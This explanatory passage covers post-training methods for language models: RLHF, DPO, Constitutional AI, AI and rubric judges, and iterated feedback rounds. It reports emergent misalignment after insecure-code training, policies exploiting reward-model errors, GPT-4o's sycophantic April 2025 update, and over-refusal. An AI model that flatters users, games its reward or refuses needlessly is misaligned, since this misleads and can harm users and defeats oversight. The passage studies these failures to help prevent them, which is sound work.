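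This account resembles the Bayesian reading of RLHF, except that the probabilities are over characters instead of responses. Each training example is evidence about the kind of character who would write it. Suppose a model assigns a 98% probability to a competent, honest assistant and 2% to a malicious one. If the honest assistant would slip a security flaw into code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%, a single example of such code raises the probability of the malicious character to about one half. If the user had asked for flawed code as a demonstration, and both characters would comply equally often, the example would not be evidence for either, and the probability would stay at 2%.

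Experiments support both predictions. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests began writing, in unrelated conversations, that they wanted to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of this.

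Studies of models' internal activity support the same view. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled this kind of broad misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* describes a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like its current character is. The direction looked very similar in base models, where it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for this view look stronger than it is.

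On this account, SFT and RLHF both shape the Assistant's character. SFT supplies examples of what the Assistant writes, and RLHF reinforces the model's own responses when they fit the character that judges prefer. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributes, since most of the experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples.

Some behaviour fits poorly with the account that a post-trained model only simulates the Assistant within a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The text ended in the user's turn, just before the result. The model gave a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the harmless problem and 1% to the other, while the base model, across many versions of the test, typically gave each about half. Under the simulation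 account, the post-trained model should have treated the coin as fair. Either the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own turns, or post-training has created preferences that don't belong to any character.

It is also unclear how far selection explains new skills. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect much larger post-training runs to give models more opportunity to develop goals and behaviour that no character in the pretraining data explains. However, they did not notice the selection account becoming a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

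## AI judges and methods without a reinforcement learning step

After SFT, InstructGPT's training used human comparisons, a reward model and PPO. Developers have since found substitutes for each, mostly to reduce labelling or computation.

| Variant | What it replaces | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | PPO, with SFT on the best-scored responses | Comparisons and reward model |
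| DPO | Reward model and PPO, with one loss on the comparisons | Comparisons and reference model |
| RLAIF | Some or all of the human judges | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
| Generative reward model | The reward model that outputs only a number | Comparisons and reinforcement learning |
| Rubric-based reward | Comparisons and the reward model trained on them | Reinforcement learning |

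### Fine-tuning on the best of many responses

In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers keep only the best responses. They then fine-tune the model on those, with the same next-token loss used for human demonstrations.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the model writes four responses, the best of them is A 24% of the time, B 57% and C 19%. A model fine-tuned to match these proportions would have an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.35 for the reference model, at a KL divergence of 0.46 from the reference model. The best possible average at that divergence is about 0.99, so the simple method is close to optimal here. However, it needs many samples to find rare good responses, and the fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected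 ones.

Rejection sampling also works when a program, not a reward model, picks the responses, in which case it involves no human feedback. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe an example in *GLM-5* (2026), their report on an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. They used rejection sampling to build SFT data for logic problems with checkable answers and to improve the data for coding and agent tasks. When a record of an agent's work contained a mistake, they kept the mistake in the text but excluded it from the loss, so that the model would learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

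### Deriving DPO from the KL-regularized optimum

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

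$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The change in a response's probability therefore gives its reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In the example with $\beta = 1$, C rises from 0.05 to 0.21, a log ratio of 1.44, and A falls from 0.70 to 0.40, a log ratio of −0.56. The log ratios differ by 2.0, as do the rewards.

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

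$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \big[ \log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) \big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $i$ is either $w$ or $l$, and Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_i$ the response's implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. This weight starts at 0.5, falls to 0.05 if the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.95 if it is 3 lower. When the researchers left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

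Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two networks during training, the policy and the frozen reference model, whereas PPO needs four. DPO still uses human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-regularized objective.

However, the loss only constrains how probable the responses in the dataset are relative to each other. If the preferred response's probability halves while the rejected one's falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the loss goes down even though the policy has moved probability to responses that nobody compared. Some developers guard against this by adding an SFT loss on the preferred response.

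Other methods relax further requirements. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SimPO drops the reference model and that KTO learns from a good-or-bad label on each response instead of from pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents SPIN alongside DPO. SPIN needs no comparisons from a judge because it assumes that each demonstration is better than the model's own attempt. It treats the demonstration as the preferred response and the attempt as the rejected one, applies a loss of the same form as DPO's, and repeats this with the updated model.

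### Old pairs and fresh responses

In the original tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. SFT on the preferred responses alone barely improved on the starting model, so the contrast with rejected responses mattered. The evidence on dialogue was weaker because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model underlying their DPO model, so they used the best of 128 samples as a stand-in for PPO.

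A later experiment separates the effect of the loss function from the effect of how recently the responses were generated. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and with GRPO. In offline DPO, the usual form, the starting model wrote all the responses before training. In online DPO, the current policy wrote new ones at every step, and in semi-online DPO, the model that wrote them was updated every few steps. An existing reward model scored the chat responses, and a program checked the mathematics answers. Each DPO pair contained the best- and worst-scored responses to a chat prompt, or a correct and an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem.

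| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

The chat scores come from a version of GPT-4 as judge. With GPT-4o as judge, GRPO came first on Arena-Hard, so the ranking of the two online methods is uncertain. Offline DPO scored lower on every test. Since the online runs used the same loss and the same source of scores, most of this gap seems to come from training offline DPO on responses written by an earlier version of the policy.

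Online DPO loses most of the original method's simplicity, because it needs a reward model or a checker and samples responses during training. The semi-online version recovers some efficiency, since many machines can write responses in parallel between updates, but in chat, updating only every 100 steps was too unstable. The online chat runs also produced longer and longer responses, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when they chose which checkpoint to keep, and AlpacaEval's score also adjusts for it.

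The study used one starting model of modest size, but other work also finds offline DPO fragile. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three studies in which DPO was more sensitive than PPO to the quality of the data. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), practitioners typically reserve DPO for models that are already aligned and for carefully cleaned data, because it performs poorly when labels are wrong. Olmo 3's use of DPO between SFT and a reinforcement learning stage is consistent with that practice.

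### Constitutional AI

While DPO changes how the policy learns from comparisons, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model instead of people to make them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, developed at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs. People wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model applied them in two phases.

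The supervised phase began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had generated the rest. After each answer, the researchers told the model to criticise what it had written and then rewrite it, using one of 16 principles drawn at random. They did this four times per prompt. In one example, the model had recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and revised it to advise the user against the idea.

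Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. This phase replaced human demonstrations of harmless behaviour. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, skipping them did not noticeably change harmlessness scores. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

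In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, usually one with only pretraining, acted as the judge. It received the conversation, one principle and the two responses as options A and B. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities the judge assigned to A and B became the label, so if it gave A 80%, the reward model learned to predict 80%. This worked much better than rounding each label to 0% or 100%.

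People still made the helpfulness comparisons. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons, and reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF. Strictly, the method is a hybrid of RLHF and RLAIF.

The researchers also let the judge reason in writing before it chose. This made its verdicts almost always close to 0% or 100%, and a policy trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the verdicts to between 40% and 60% made the policy behave better.

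Crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they rated the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models also almost never evaded sensitive questions, whereas the RLHF model often gave stock refusals.

This result doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because evaluators marked down the human-trained model for a habit its training data had encouraged. The crowdworkers who supplied the earlier harmlessness data had rewarded evasive answers, while those who evaluated the new models had instructions to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The experiment does show how quickly developers can change the training target with written principles. They could rewrite a principle and have the model relabel the pairs,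 whereas human labels would have to be collected again.

AI feedback can also be over-optimized. After too much training, the policy became too harsh towards users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to harmful prompts.

### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply its instructions to situations they did not cover. Anthropic replaced the 2023 constitution on January 21, 2026, with a document that is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude’s new constitution* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude and lists several Claude models among its authors.

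The main change in Claude's new constitution is the shift from short instructions to explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes it as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules. A few absolute prohibitions remain, such as one against helping with biological weapons. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. The principles served the same two purposes in 2022.

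Claude also learns the content of the document itself. Willison recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values, and Askell confirmed that the text was part of the model's training. In the 2022 method, the policy instead learned from revisions and scores based on the principles. The new constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, but Anthropic says some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

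### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning, such as a check of each step in a proof, and then gives a verdict, rather than outputting only a number. People can read the reasoning, and writing it out lets the model use abilities that it has little chance to use when it outputs only a number.

Developers often train such judges with reinforcement learning (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *RM-OPD*). The judge reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique and picks the response it judges better. It receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the preference label and 0 otherwise. The judge thus goes through its own post-training, in which the preference label serves as the correct answer, much as a known answer does in training on mathematics problems.

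If a judge is rewarded only for its verdict, a critique full of errors earns the full reward as long as it ends with the right verdict. Training on several subjects also creates conflicts between them. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter judge, training on mathematics raised its accuracy in mathematics from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding code and then safety raised safety accuracy to 82.2% but lowered mathematics accuracy to 92.6%. Su and colleagues therefore trained a separate judge for each subject and combined them into one by on-policy distillation. This raised average accuracy by about 5% compared with training on all subjects together.

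Rubrics make the judge's criteria explicit. In Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, GPT-5 writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt before the policy has written anything. A second model marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. With weights $w_i$ and marks $v_i$, the rubric score is

$$s_r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

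Short programs check requirements such as a word limit, and the share that the response passes is $s_c$. The second model also rates the whole response from 0 to 10, and dividing by ten gives $s_g$. The reward combines the three:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Suppose a response fully meets a criterion with weight 3, partly meets one with weight 2 and misses one with weight 1. Its rubric score is 4/6, or 0.67. If it also passes one of two program checks and gets an overall rating of 8 out of 10, the reward with $\alpha = 1$ is 0.66. The overall rating is meant to capture qualities, such as coherence, that the separate criteria don't cover.

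On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge picks the better response, this procedure raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 66.3% to 78.1%. It raised a newer Qwen model from 80.0% to 85.1%, just above the 84.1% of a conventional reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Rubrics therefore made a general-purpose model competitive with a trained reward model, although each score cost much more to produce.

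Using the combination as a reward for reinforcement learning improved all four models that Weng and colleagues trained. Qwen3 4B, for example, rose from 29.4 to 35.9 on a test of following exact instructions and from 59.4 to 79.8 on creative writing. The gain in following instructions is more reliable because programs can check the results. Language models score the writing test, and part of the larger gain may come from their giving high scores to the same kinds of writing as the model that supplied the reward.

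### GLM-5's three kinds of reward

Large pipelines combine these methods. GLM-5 has a general reinforcement learning stage, after its stages for reasoning and agent tasks, that aims at correct answers, a natural and empathetic manner, and high quality in particular tasks such as translation and role-play. Its developers use three sources of reward and give these reasons:

| Source of reward | Strength | Weakness |
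|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a fixed rule can express |
| Scalar reward models | Low variance and efficient training | The policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns |
| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit in this way | Higher variance |

The variance comes partly from sampling. A scalar model always gives the same response the same score, while a generative model may produce different reasoning each time it evaluates a response and so reach a different judgment. Averaging several evaluations would reduce the variance but take more compute.

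Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues support combining rewards. When they trained a model only on chat, using a scalar reward model, its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. When they trained on both chat and mathematics problems with checked answers, the score rose from 47.4 to 57.3, and both chat scores were higher than after training on chat alone.

The GLM-5 team also brought human writing back into this stage, adding responses by human experts as examples of style and quality. It had found that optimising on model-written responses alone tends to produce recognisably machine-like text, often wordy and formulaic.

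### What remains of the human judgement

When AI judges replace human ones, people still influence the process, but at an earlier point. In Constitutional AI, people wrote the principles, the worked examples for the judge and many of the prompts, and they made all the helpfulness comparisons. Weng and colleagues used no human comparisons of their own but relied on judges that other developers had already post-trained. Even in ordinary RLHF, as Bai and colleagues point out, the reward comes directly from a model and only indirectly from people.

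An AI judge trained on human comparisons uses past human choices to assess new responses. It can make far more judgments than people could, perhaps more consistently, but it adds no new human opinions. If nine people judge a pair of responses independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Nine verdicts from one model improve accuracy much less, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Millions of AI labels may therefore contain little more information about what people want than the comparisons, principles and text used to build the judge.

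How much this matters depends on what the human judgements were for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators, the people who label the data, can have:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. If the two disagree, the designers are free to overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Annotators provide information that the designers lack, either about facts, such as a safe dose of a drug, or about what a community thinks, such as which words it finds offensive.
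- **Authority.** Annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the wider population. Their decision counts because of who they are, even if the designers think it mistaken.

Each role requires a different approach to selecting annotators and handling their disagreements. Designers who want to extend their own judgement should select annotators who agree with them and can treat disagreement as noise. Designers who want to know what a community thinks should recruit a representative group and preserve its disagreements, so they should not remove people for giving unusual answers. When annotators are given authority, Coyne also requires them to be selected randomly or representatively, and the designers to agree to be bound by the result.

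InstructGPT mostly fits the first role, since OpenAI screened labellers for agreement with its researchers and answered their questions about hard cases. Anthropic's early RLHF work is closer to the second, because it let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne's example of the third is jury learning, a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which groups of annotators determine a classifier's decision, and in what proportions.

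Many projects mix the roles without saying so. When instructions ask only for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs, annotators have to guess whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own views, which may explain some of the low agreement among them. A company may also understate its responsibility by presenting its system as reflecting the judgement of a crowd while making the real decisions itself.

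An AI judge can fill some of these roles better than others. It is well suited to extension, since designers can write down what they want and check whether the judge follows it. Coyne describes the principles in Constitutional AI this way, and suggests that the model's application of them supplies a kind of evidence, drawn from the moral views and word usage in its pretraining text. It is hard to establish whose views these are. Authority is the most difficult role for an AI judge to fill, because on Coyne's account it depends on who the judges are, and a model is not a member of the public. People can still hold authority by choosing the principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI, a variant in which a representative group outside the company chooses them.

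Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different qualities. Designers would decide the tone, people with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, and a representative group would decide how to handle political controversies. This would cost more than a single process, and someone would still have to decide how much weight each quality gets when the scores conflict. Coyne doesn't solve that problem, but notes that any method that adds several qualities into one reward already contains such weights.

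## Repeated rounds of feedback before and after release

During RLHF, a policy's responses become less like those the reward model learned from, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Many developers therefore collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Some continue these rounds after release, using feedback from users.

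### Why the first comparisons are not enough

Suppose only 1% of the starting model's responses are as good as those the trained policy now writes routinely. Both responses in a random pair from the starting model would then be that good only once in 10,000 times, so 44,000 comparisons would include only about four such pairs. The reward model would have many examples for learning to tell good responses from bad ones, but almost none for learning to tell good from excellent, which further training requires.

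In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a policy learns to exploit errors in its reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors that the other reward model didn't share. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share, so it probably understates the problem.

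Better responses are also harder to rank. The project's final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on responses from the initial model, but only 67% on those from RLHF policies. One reason is that two excellent responses usually have similar scores. Another is that the data contains few excellent responses, which new comparisons can fix directly.

Each round of what Bai and colleagues call iterated online RLHF has four steps:

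1. The latest policy, often alongside other versions, responds to new prompts.
2. People compare the responses.
3. The developers add these comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model.
4. They train a new policy against it, which writes responses for the next round.

Bai and colleagues trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the previous one. Each round therefore passed on data rather than parameters, which are what the stages of a single pipeline pass on. RLHF can make responses less varied, so each policy may supply a narrower range of responses to compare. To counter this, the researchers had several versions write responses at once, which also showed which version people preferred.

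*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that the loop is also expensive and slow because people have to judge new responses in every round. *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describe how Meta nevertheless ran it on a much larger scale.

| Project | Schedule | Human comparisons | How the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Roughly weekly updates for about five weeks | About 162,000, including 22,000 from the weekly phase | PPO |
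| Llama 2, 2023 | Five RLHF versions, 14 weekly batches of data | 1,418,091 | Rejection sampling, with PPO added last |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Six rounds | New batches in every round | SFT, partly on rejection-sampled responses, then DPO |

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two responses at each turn. They first made 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, using an initial model not trained with RLHF. They then made another 54,000, nearly all for helpfulness, using a system that usually generated 16 responses and kept the ones a reward model scored highest. In the weekly phase, they compared responses from RLHF policies and judged only helpfulness.

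Crowdworkers preferred the models from the weekly phase to earlier RLHF models, but the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison of two policies trained with the same settings. The reward model for one was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses, and the reward model for the other was trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with data from all three phases.

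This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. However, a third of the mixed data came from the 16-response system, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. The researchers also suspect that their crowdworkers became better judges during the project, which would have improved the later data. The updates didn't solve over-optimization either, since crowdworkers' ratings still didn't match the reward models' predictions.

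New rounds of feedback help only if the judges' task brings out better responses. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, which then became part of the conversation. The model therefore learned what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Some early versions of the model recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would not have supplied the missing examples, so Bai and colleagues planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead.

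### Five versions of Llama 2

Before training each new version of Llama 2, Meta had annotators compare responses from the latest models. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and gained experience. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict.

Up to the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, with answers drawn from the latest 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It trained the smaller models on the large model's selected answers. After the fourth version, Meta applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling. Repeated rounds make rejection sampling more like PPO, because each round samples from an updated model.

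The early rounds also caused some forgetting. Through the third version, each model trained only on samples from its immediate predecessor, and the third was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions. It reports that this helped considerably, but gives no figures.

Meta tracked Llama 2's progress by how often it beat ChatGPT. By the scores of Meta's own reward models, Llama 2 was ahead on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, although the final version still won more than 60% of the time. When people compared the largest Llama 2 with ChatGPT for helpfulness, they preferred Llama 2 on 36% of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5%, and called 31.5% a tie. These numbers are not strictly comparable because the prompts and the treatment of ties differed. Still, the lead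 was largest when measured by the kind of reward model used in training, so the gains from round to round are probably smaller than those scores suggest.

As the models improved, annotators more often found the two responses about equally good. The helpfulness reward model predicted their choice 80.7% of the time when they thought one response was significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. Later comparisons were therefore harder to learn from. Meta also moved to harder prompts over time. The reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended.

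### Six rounds of Llama 3

In each round of feedback for Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons it had. For rejection sampling, the latest chat model usually generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and Meta used the reward model to select the best. Meta then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the selected responses and other examples, and finished with DPO.

For DPO, Meta mainly used the newest comparisons, which made it more like the online version that did better in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following exact instructions. The final training process had no reinforcement learning step, so it counts as RLHF only in the looser sense.

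Annotators chose the better of two responses and, for some prompts, also edited it, which gave a ranking of three with the edited version first. Over successive rounds, Meta also made the prompts more complex in areas where the latest model still lagged.

Bad habits could also pass from one round to the next, because each round's model generated much of the SFT data for the following round. In early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data and used simple rules to remove or rebalance them.

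According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude were going through many rounds of training by 2026. Some newer recipes need fewer successive versions because they train specialised models and merge them.

### Learning from users

Users of a released product can provide far more feedback than hired judges. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI post-trained the model again, using SFT and then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour), and whether users liked them.

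ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike a paid annotator, a user normally rates one response on its own, has no written guidelines, and chooses whether to vote. The user also wrote the prompt and may have a personal stake in the answer. A thumbs-down is still useful because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may like an answer because it is right or because it agrees with them.

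### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sound answers. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

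The tests before release had mostly looked good. Automated evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the evaluations that could block a release measured it. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and it later called that decision wrong.

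The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. It relied on thumbs votes, users' preferences between responses, and how much they used the product. Training had just rewarded the model for good votes, so a good test result could not show whether the votes were a sound goal.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend. Late on Sunday, April 27, it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

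OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Suppose, for example, that the original reward gives a candid answer 0.3 points more than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference 0.2 points towards the flattering one. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.1 ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead. With a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05, the best policy multiplies the candid answer's odds against the flattering one by 7.4 after one change, and divides them by 7.4 after both.

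This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-based reward. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first post presents votes as a regular part of training, while its second says that the April update added a reward based on them. Both may be true if OpenAI had previously used the votes in another way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because its possible effects are poorly understood.

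OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process, and experts' hands-on impressions get more weight.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.
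- Training gives more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How preference training can reward agreement

The GPT-4o episode involved users' votes, but ordinary comparisons can produce the same bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user holds a false belief. A response either agrees with the belief or corrects it. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, the best policy under a KL penalty changes this probability by

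$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ its average over correcting ones. Sycophancy grows if $m_1$ is larger. Suppose agreeing responses always score 0.5 more than correcting ones, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time after training. A model that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%, so one that is confident of the facts is much less affected.

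The bias in the reward comes from the judges. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log odds that judges prefer agreement. Averaging log odds lets a few strong preferences outweigh many weak ones. If judges prefer agreement 60% of the time in each of nine pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth pair, they choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log odds slightly favour correction.

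Judges may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts. ChatGPT users do this when they vote, and so did Anthropic's crowdworkers. The researchers have not tested this, but it gives developers a reason to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge at least some of the responses.

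One study tested how often reward models favour agreement. It used factual questions accompanied by a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, publicly available reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. In a separate comparison, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart.

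*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that more preference data cannot fix sycophancy, because a choice between two responses leaves out much of what the judge values but still captures simple features such as agreement with the user. More comparisons from judges with the same bias would indeed only teach that bias more precisely. But reward models favoured correction over agreement on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, so preference data doesn't always reward agreement. Developers can also change the judges, their instructions or the reward itself.

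Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or 0.5 in the example, which cancels the advantage of agreement. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a response supports the user only through its emphasis or tone.

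### How far sycophancy has fallen

On factual questions, some newer models are much less likely than older ones to give in to pressure. In a test that attached a false answer from a supposed authority to multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 accepted the false answer 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 4%. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on its sycophancy tests than Claude Opus 4.1.

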